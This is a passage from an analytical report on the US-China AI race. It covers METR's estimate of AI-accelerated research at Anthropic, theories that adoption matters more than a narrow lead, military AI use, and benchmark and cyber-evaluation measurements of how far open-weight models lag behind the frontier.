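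Staff gave much higher figures for themselves. Those using the strongest internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in an informal poll and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

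Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the staff's figure and METR's might both be right. Overall capability comes from training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra puts the requirement at two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

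speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute).

With experiment compute fixed, tripling the speed takes nine times the labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that Anthropic's researchers need to work about ten times faster. That is close to the 12 times they reported, though Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward in response to the report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive of their earlier forecasts had put the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 below 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define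 this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it.

Their methods give different dates. Extrapolating from staff reports of higher productivity gives mid-2028, while a fuller model that assumes the 1.7 figure has a median of February 2027. When they also fitted the model to a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

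Others doubt the measured speed-up itself. Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, the test scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

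The index also favors tasks that are easy to grade, while real research is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at internal data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real research work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable detail, so these findings don't directly contradict METR's. But they suggest that progress on well-specified tasks may overstate how quickly AI is taking over research.

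The most important doubt about leads is that, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. A company can double its own pace and still not gain on its competitors if they are speeding up too. METR offers two explanations for the difference: Anthropic may have been catching up, or it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. If it was catching up, part of the speed-up is a follower's progress and is little evidence of whether leaders pull away.

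### What could stop the compounding

Cotra's formula also shows how hard the fivefold speed-up would be to achieve. If algorithms supply half of progress, they would have to improve nine times as fast, which takes 81 times the labor if experiment compute stays the same. If they supply two-thirds, they would have to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labor. Ideas getting harder to find would raise both labor estimates. AI might eventually supply that much labor, since a company can run many copies of a model, but the copies need chips to run on, and so do the experiments.

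Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, but whether the process can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If only labor matters, growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If experiments matter as much as labor and the compute for them is fixed, r has to be above 2 for growth to speed up. The same AI researchers could therefore produce runaway growth or a boost that fades, depending on how much experimentation new ideas require.

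Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has built a simple model of the runaway case, and Lifland and colleagues use it as one of their forecasts. In the model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration. That condition is disputed, so the model is better evidence of how fast runaway growth would be than of whether it will happen.

METR found no obstacles at Anthropic in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae notes that METR's understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment and that METR has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these obstacles.

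Compounding also gives the leader less of an advantage if its rivals automate their own research. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Amodei describes self-improvement as already "starting to happen" across the industry. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. None of these statements measures a speed-up as METR tried to, but together they make it unlikely that Anthropic will be the only company with one.

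These companies are all American, so even if compounding gives none of them an edge over the others, it could still widen their lead over China. A Chinese developer could also automate research with its own models, and Kimi K3's performance on coding tests suggests that some of this is already possible. The number of chips the developer has may matter more. By Cotra's formula, a developer with the same AI and human labor as the leader but a tenth of the experiment compute would improve its algorithms about a third as fast. If AI does most of the labor and has to run on the same scarce chips, the developer would also have only a tenth of the labor, and would improve its algorithms a tenth as fast.

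The formula makes the follower's position look worse than it is, though, because it describes a developer that discovers everything itself, without the leaks that help real followers. Compounding can widen the leaders' lead only if they keep both their models and their methods from rivals.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Anthropic had at least three unreleased models when METR visited. The company finished training one in July, another between August and September, and a third between September and October. Rodriguez says all three were better than anything the public had seen. Anthropic's researchers were using such models in their work while outsiders were still comparing older ones.

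Leaving out unreleased models also hides some of the acceleration. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

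A public comparison understates the lead only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does:

real lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

If Chinese models trail by seven months in public, and American developers hold each model for four months before release while Chinese developers hold theirs for one, the real lag is ten months. For the lag to be 12 months, Trump's lower figure, American developers would have to hold models five months longer than Chinese developers do. For his upper figure of 18 months, the difference would have to be 11 months. When METR's visit ended, Anthropic had held the oldest of the three models for three to four months. Withholding could therefore account for much of the difference between seven months and a year, but it seems unlikely to explain a lag of 18 months. METR saw only one company, and Chinese developers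 may have unreleased models of their own.

Withholding a model also makes it harder to copy, because rivals can't distill a model they can't query. A leader can keep its methods private too. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying, about the redactions in METR's report, that revealing exactly what is driving the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

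But secrecy also makes claims about a hidden lead very hard to check. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR got 1.97 when it ran the company's private figures, which is too close to two to be reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In this case outsiders had underestimated what a company had, but a government or company could also use secrecy to exaggerate its lead.

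### Stolen models

A company that withholds a model still has to keep its weights on computers that someone might break into. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has China steal the weights of the leading American model and stay nearly level as a result. Outside the scenario, Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the weights. These are one group's predictions, not records of actual thefts, so they show that withholding has a weak point but not how often anyone will exploit it.

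A stolen training recipe would be less useful than stolen weights, at least at first, because the thief would still have to train the model, which takes months and many chips. With the weights, the thief could run the model immediately, study it, alter it and use it for research. Stealing the weights would cancel the time the leader had gained by withholding the model, and might also give the thief some of the research speed-up.

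A theft wouldn't necessarily make the two sides equal for long. Suppose the thief catches up on the day of the theft but has too few chips to speed up its own research, while the leader works at twice the old pace. A year later the thief is again behind by 12 months of progress at the old pace, which the leader covers in six months. If the leader works at five times the old pace, the gap is 48 months. To stay level, the thief would need to steal again or get enough chips to make full use of what it took. This may be why the AI Futures Project could also predict, in a post that Astral Codex Ten lists as "Why America Wins", that the United States would stay ahead of China in the near future.

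Better security would make the advantage last longer. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's plan to have security that can stop the world's best-resourced hackers by the time AI doubles its rate of progress. Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed that threshold and is still evaluating the implications.

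## The case that adoption matters more than the lead

A country gains little from having the best AI model until its companies, public services and armed forces put it to use. Some political scientists therefore think governments worry too much about who is ahead and too little about who uses the technology well. Jeffrey Ding makes this argument about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Michael Horowitz made a similar one about military power in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), before today's language models existed.

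Suppose the leader's AI makes the work it helps with 30% more productive, but only 10% of the economy uses it, so the economy as a whole gains 3%. A follower has an older model that adds only 20%, but 40% of the follower's economy uses it, for a gain of 8%. To match that without wider use, the leader would need a model that adds 80%.

### How general technologies make countries powerful

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving for a long time, have uses in most industries, and become more valuable as people combine them with other inventions. According to the older "leading-sector" theory, a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and keeping rivals out of it. Ding thinks the older theory misses most of the benefit of a general-purpose technology, which comes from all the other industries that use it.

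Ding explains the mechanism again in a reply to reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). Once a technology exists, firms in many countries can get it, but few people know how to fit it to a particular factory or office. Some countries train large numbers of ordinary engineers to do this through what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", which included night lectures at mechanics' institutes in the First Industrial Revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age. These engineers adapt the technology to one industry after another, and productivity eventually rises across the economy.

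Ding uses this to explain why the United States overtook Britain before the First World War. American firms spread basic chemical processes across many industries, and did the same with machine tools, which shape metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. The leading-sector theory suggests that Germany should have gained the most, because it had the star chemists and dominated the chemical industry. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, a 2023 essay that draws on Ding's work, Schneider and Mittelsteadt add that the United States made up for inventing less than Germany by training more chemical engineers, who could apply European discoveries.

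Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Ding as saying that more than five decades passed before the key electrical inventions significantly changed manufacturing productivity. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and swapping the engine for an electric motor changed little. Owners gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. They also needed workers with new skills and power stations with steam turbines. When adoption takes that long, getting an invention a year early gives very little advantage.

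Japan in the 1980s is a harder test, because it led in consumer electronics and semiconductors and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because American firms spread computers more widely through the economy, helped by a larger supply of software engineers. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan had too few people to catch up and then failed to reform its economy. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. That answers the point about population, but Japan's failure to reform could still explain much of what followed.

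Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also writing in the roundtable, want Ding to say in advance which institutions spread a technology well, instead of inferring it from which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that the book doesn't specify this. The theory is therefore better for explaining why countries succeeded in the past than for predicting which will succeed next.

### China's diffusion deficit

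Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Ding's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) uses the Soviet Union as the precedent. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and US policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But a comparison of countries in nine areas of technology ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them throughout the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that the average technology in use in every major Soviet industry lagged behind that of the United States and Western Europe. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

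In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) told a congressional commission that China has the same problem. The 2020 Global Innovation Index ranks countries on many indicators, some of which Ding sorted into an innovation group and a diffusion group. The innovation group includes the research spending of a country's top three firms, and the diffusion group includes links between businesses and universities.

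| Average world rank | China | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 places |
| Diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 | 20.3 places |

China ranks 33 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, while the United States ranks 15 places lower. Ding also found that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and industrial software, although mobile payments and high-speed rail had spread quickly. On an index of access to and use of information technology, China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States.

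For AI, Ding counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. China had 29 in 2020–2021 and the United States had 159. This count is an odd way to estimate how many people can install AI in a factory, because it measures research and ignores how many students each university trains. Ding's more relevant finding is that between 2015 and 2019, American researchers in industry coauthored more than twice as many AI papers with academics as their Chinese counterparts did.

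These figures all predate ChatGPT, and the information technology index is from 2017. Ding still held the same view in January 2026, when he told the South China Morning Post that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide the contest (interview reposted in *China vs. USA*, 2026). Other writers now see adoption as a Chinese strength. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points to the wide use of China's models, many of which are cheap and open to download. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard says China's strategy puts adoption first but that deployment is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai.

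Cheap models remove one obstacle to adoption for everyone, including American firms, which can download them too. Foreign use of Chinese models also doesn't show that Chinese factories and hospitals are using AI well. Ding's historical argument is stronger than the evidence that China lags in adopting AI today. Showing such a lag would require recent figures on how much of each economy uses AI and what it gains.

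### Money and organization

Ding told the commission that this evidence applies less to military power, where the ability to invent may deserve more weight. Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory" deals with armed forces directly. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarizes it, a state adopting a new way of fighting needs both enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

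Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that the financial side of adoption depends on how much each unit costs and on whether the technology has a commercial market or only a military one. The organizational side is harder to measure. Change is difficult when it alters what a force considers its main task, or when it threatens the status of a powerful group, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Expensive innovations favor rich states, but disruptive ones can hurt the strongest forces, because it is hard to convince officers that they need to change when they believe they already lead the world.

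Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it saw carriers mainly as a source of planes to spot targets for them. The Japanese and US navies used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed naval warfare. Britain had the technology first and enough money to build ships, but it fell behind because of how it used carriers.

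Organizational capacity is hard to measure, and critics have attacked Horowitz's way of doing it. For terrorist groups, which his theory also covers, he uses a group's age to estimate how rigid it is and therefore how likely it is to resist a new method such as suicide bombing. According to a critique published by H-Diplo/ISSF, using age doesn't fit the management research behind the theory, and size would be a better measure. An army's capacity to adopt AI is similarly hard to measure, because counting its chips is much easier than judging whether its officers will change their habits.

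In 2018, Horowitz described two ways that narrow AI systems, each built for a single task, could affect the balance of power. If military AI stayed close to commercial AI, it would spread quickly and first movers would gain little. If the most useful military AI came from defense research, or needed more computing power than most states could afford, first movers would keep a larger advantage. Today's general-purpose models, some of which anyone can download, make the first outcome look more likely for the models themselves. It is much less clear that they make it more likely for the military systems that use them.

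### What an army can't download

Copying a model's weights takes little time or money, although an army still needs chips to run them. The rest of a military AI system is much harder to copy. The model may need data from the army's own sensors, in a form it can use, and much of that data is secret. Soldiers have to learn when to trust its answers, and officers have to decide which decisions it may affect. Somebody also has to buy the system, connect it to older equipment and keep it working.

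Imagine that finding a target takes 30 minutes, analyzing the images 60, approving the strike 45 and carrying it out 15, for a total of 150 minutes. An army that uses AI to cut the analysis to 6 minutes brings the total down to 96. A rival with a model twice as fast takes 93 minutes, which is 3 minutes less. The first army could save more than 22 minutes by halving the time its officers take to approve a strike, though they might also approve more bad strikes.

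Armed forces also have trouble buying software. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, lists opaque and burdensome procurement among the obstacles to closer work between defense ministries and technology companies. Ding's *Research* page summarizes an article in which Ding traces some military accidents to decisions that developers made years earlier, often with little input from the people who would use the software. One case is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An army that copies another's software may also copy such flaws, without the experience that would help it notice them.

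Ding and Allan Dafoe have also studied how electricity affected war. They conclude that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but after a delay, and that forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry gain the most. This seems to favor the United States and China over almost everyone else, but experts disagree about which of the two is better at bringing civilian technology into its armed forces. Ding finds that China lags significantly behind the United States. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* is more favorable to China, arguing that its policy of "military-civil fusion" could give it a long-term advantage. The policy rests partly on laws that make companies cooperate with the state, but a company can obey such a law without making its product more useful to soldiers.

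### Are AI models as hard to copy as stealth fighters?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become so complex that even stolen plans don't help followers much. They therefore doubt many scholars' assumption that a latecomer can save time and money by copying the leader's research. A modern fighter has a huge number of interacting parts (more than 300,000 in the F-35, according to Horowitz), and engineers learn how to make them work together through years of testing and failure. Much of that knowledge is in experienced teams and factories, so a spy can't copy it from a computer.

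Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Germany imitated British battleships fairly quickly. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite having access to global markets and, through cyber espionage, to some American secrets. They conclude that the growing complexity of weapons has outweighed the help that followers get from trade and better communications.

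This argument only partly applies to downloadable models. A thief with the plans for a jet engine still has to build the engine, but someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product. But they still don't know how to train the next model, because they don't have the developer's experienced staff or the lessons from its failed experiments.

The argument applies more strongly to the weapon that uses the model. An army that guides a drone with a downloaded model still needs cameras, radio links that survive jamming, and people who have tested the drone against decoys. A cheap drone has far fewer parts than a stealth fighter, so a follower can probably build a useful drone much sooner than a useful fighter. Models that anyone can download should therefore help followers most with planning, intelligence analysis and simple weapons, and least with fighters, submarines and the networks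 that connect them.

### What armed forces have done with AI

Project Maven shows how long adoption can take. The Belfer Center says the US Department of Defense set it up in April 2017 and worked with Google on neural networks that find and classify targets in surveillance data. The software company Palantir later took it over, and NATO now uses a version called the Maven Smart System. Horowitz noted in 2018 that the basic task is the same as tagging vacation photos, so the technique was already common in civilian life. The department still spent years turning that technique into a system that commanders could use in a large war.

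The most dramatic reports of Maven's use come from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, although The Next Web quotes Amodei as saying he does not know what role, if any, Claude played in that strike.

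These reports are good evidence that the US military has adopted AI for targeting on a large scale. They don't show how many of the 1,000 strikes it could have carried out without AI, since the number also depends on aircraft, munitions and earlier planning. They also don't establish whether the AI, the old intelligence or the people using them caused the deaths at Minab. If the press accounts are right, the US military got faster at striking targets without improving as much at checking them.

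Ukraine has adopted AI under much greater pressure, without a leading AI developer of its own. According to the Belfer Center, Ukraine used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which helped it locate Russian troops and make precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. Bego notes that Ukraine has also used large numbers of cheap drones, along with commercial systems such as the Starlink satellite network. Ukraine's use of these tools is well documented, but it is hard to tell how much of the success at Kherson came from the AI rather than from the satellite images, missiles and soldiers. Still, Ukraine is a strong example of Horowitz's theory, because a country fighting for survival has good reason to overcome the habits that slow adoption in peacetime.

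There is less evidence on open-weight models. The Belfer Center reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations without human help. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT, which could gather intelligence and answer questions. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce this because anyone could download the model.

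Both reports describe research, and neither shows that Chinese combat units used the models in operations. Reuters noted that the researchers didn't say whether ChatBIT had entered service. Armed forces may well use such models in secret, since they can run them on their own computers without the developer knowing. They can also buy access to closed models. The Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their bans on military use, which lets smaller states license models they couldn't afford to build.

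### If AI can do the engineers' work

Ding's theory depends on a shortage of people who can fit a technology to its many uses, and AI might end that shortage. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. Ding's reply doesn't address this question. An AI system that did the work of skilled engineers could, unlike electricity, help redesign a factory, write the software and train the staff. A country short of engineers could run more copies of the system instead of waiting a generation for its universities to train more.

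Faster adoption would make a short lead far more valuable. If adoption takes 20 years, a seven-month lead covers only about 3% of it. If AI cuts adoption to 14 months, the same lead covers half. Slow adoption protects rivals today because they get a similar model before the leader can make full use of its own. If adoption were fast, the leader might reorganize much of its economy or armed forces before its rivals had an equally capable model.

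Better models could also outweigh wider use. In the earlier example, the follower gained 8% by using a weaker model in 40% of its economy. Suppose the leader's next model can do whole jobs and triples output wherever it is used. The leader would gain 20% even if it still used the model in only a tenth of its economy. The follower would need the better model to pull ahead, because using the old one everywhere would only bring it level.

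Adoption is already very fast in at least one place, Anthropic, which handed Claude a sizable share of its research work within months. But the company makes the model, employs many of the people who understand it best, and does most of its work on computers. Hospitals and ports have equipment to replace, and according to an interview from Harvard Kennedy School, leading in language models doesn't automatically bring a lead in using AI in the physical world.

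Followers would also benefit from AI engineers once they had them. These engineers could reduce the shortage of skills that Ding thinks holds China back, and a Chinese model seven months behind might do this almost as well as an American one. The leader's gain would depend on what it could finish in those seven months. It could probably rewrite a lot of software and reorganize some offices, but it would have trouble replacing a fleet of ships.

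Armed forces would still face the obstacles Horowitz describes. An AI system could write a new training manual overnight, but pilots might resist a plan that replaced them with drones, and commanders would have to decide how far to trust the system before seeing it work in a war. A force that went ahead without first working through these problems would adopt AI sooner but risk discovering its mistakes in combat.

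## How far behind the followers are

Estimates published in 2026 put the followers anywhere from a couple of weeks to ten months behind. The shortest came after Kimi K3's release in July, when Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks. The longest comes from tests with secret questions. Most of the others fall between three and eight months. The estimates differ mainly because the testers chose different tasks and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

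### The lag on general tests

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on its index. For the first, in October 2025, it took each score both groups had reached since January 2023 and counted the months between when the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached it. The average was 3.5 months, which Epoch rounds down to three in its headline, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot over the period. It closed completely for part of 2024 because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

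For the second estimate, the four-month average from May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day of the year so far with earlier leaders. It recalculated its whole index many times on random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also estimated the gap at four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

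Epoch's 5% rule favors followers. An open-weight model could score below the frontier model in 94 of 100 recalculations and still count as level, which is why the lag grows to six months if the follower has to score strictly higher. The score gap averaged 8 points, or about seven months at the frontier's recent pace, which also supports the longer figure. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had both come out five months earlier.

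Comparisons between countries tend to give longer lags than comparisons between open and closed models. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put China six and a half months behind the United States in December 2026, and Epoch's average for China since 2023 is seven months. Part of the difference is due to Llama, which is American and so shortened the open-weight lag in 2024 but not China's lag. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, so the two comparisons should give similar lags, and under Epoch's stricter rule they do.

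Besides unreleased models, Epoch gives one other reason its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do much worse on private tests than on public ones.

### When the questions are secret

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the company's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI, using different tests, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

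| Test | Are the questions public? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 60% | 44% | −16 |
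| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 63% | 46% | −17 |

DeepSeek's claim holds up on the mathematics and science tests, but V4 Pro is far behind on the two tests with questions that developers can't easily get. Secrecy can't fully explain this, because the cyber questions are public and the gap there is nearly as large. The cyber and software tests both require the model to work through a task with tools instead of answering a question. Followers seem to do worse both when they can't have practiced on the test and when the work is longer. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only part of the test, so that row is less certain than the others.

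The same thing happened with GLM-5.2 in June. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it about level with Opus 4.8 on public mathematics tests, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a set of instructions that Z.ai recommends, so a tester who left them out could have reported a longer lag.

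The forum analysis that timed DeepSeek's R1 against o1-preview looked for this effect across many more models, using 17 benchmarks. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each one. This gave about 110 gaps. The current lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

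The likely explanation is that followers train on tasks that resemble the public tests. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new reinforcement learning practice tasks, and the companies just behind them, many of them Chinese, buy those tasks later at a steep discount. A developer can also commission practice tasks that imitate a particular benchmark. Jack Clark says in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 has some brittleness that suggests Moonshot tuned it to benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but CAISI's results for the other two Chinese developers are also consistent with tuning to benchmarks.

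The estimate of eight to ten months could still overstate the followers' lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. The private benchmarks also cover different subjects from the public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis are private, so the analysis can't separate the effect of secrecy from followers' difficulty with reasoning. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the models on its own servers, and it still estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind.

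### The lag on cyber tasks

Governments care most about the lag on dangerous skills, and testers have measured it best for cyber attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first public estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work suited to a data analyst to work that requires a security expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

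AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

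AISI treats the longer lag on simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck on a particular problem or lost track of a long job. The short tasks provide the least evidence about the skills that matter most, because only eight of the 70 are at expert level. AISI also didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

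In October, Epoch AI found a longer lag for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on its cyber index, matching closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, and its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that most of them measure one skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Z.ai's own tests again made the model look better, ranking it first among all models on a public cyber benchmark called CyberGym, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

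### The joint test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 trailed the leader by only three points on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, which made it the best candidate for a follower that had really caught up. Within a week of its release, the British and American institutes published the results of their joint tests of its cyber skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They concluded that it was well ahead of GLM-5.2 on these tasks but significantly below the best recent models.

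On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome the benchmark records, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. When CAISI ran the same benchmark earlier in July, two American models released in April scored higher than Kimi K3, with GPT-5.5 at 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57%. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that run rather than 24%, so scores from the two reports are not exactly comparable, but Kimi K3 was probably still behind models that were three months old.

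In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half of the work. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had finished it in six and seven. At those rates, the best models' odds of finishing are roughly 14 to 21 times Kimi K3's, but ten attempts are too few to be sure of the size of the difference.

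These results are preliminary. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they calculated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no one defending it, so finishing the attack doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. The institutes didn't convert the results into months, but the results make a gap of only a couple of weeks seem unlikely, at least in cyber skills. Kimi K3 had nearly matched the leaders on a broad index but was still far behind them on the tasks that worry governments most.

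### One model, several lags

Different testers have measured how far GLM-5.2 lags, and their results vary with the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates one of these lags by applying the Artificial Analysis index to every model.

| Who measured GLM-5.2, and on what | Older model it matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
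| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
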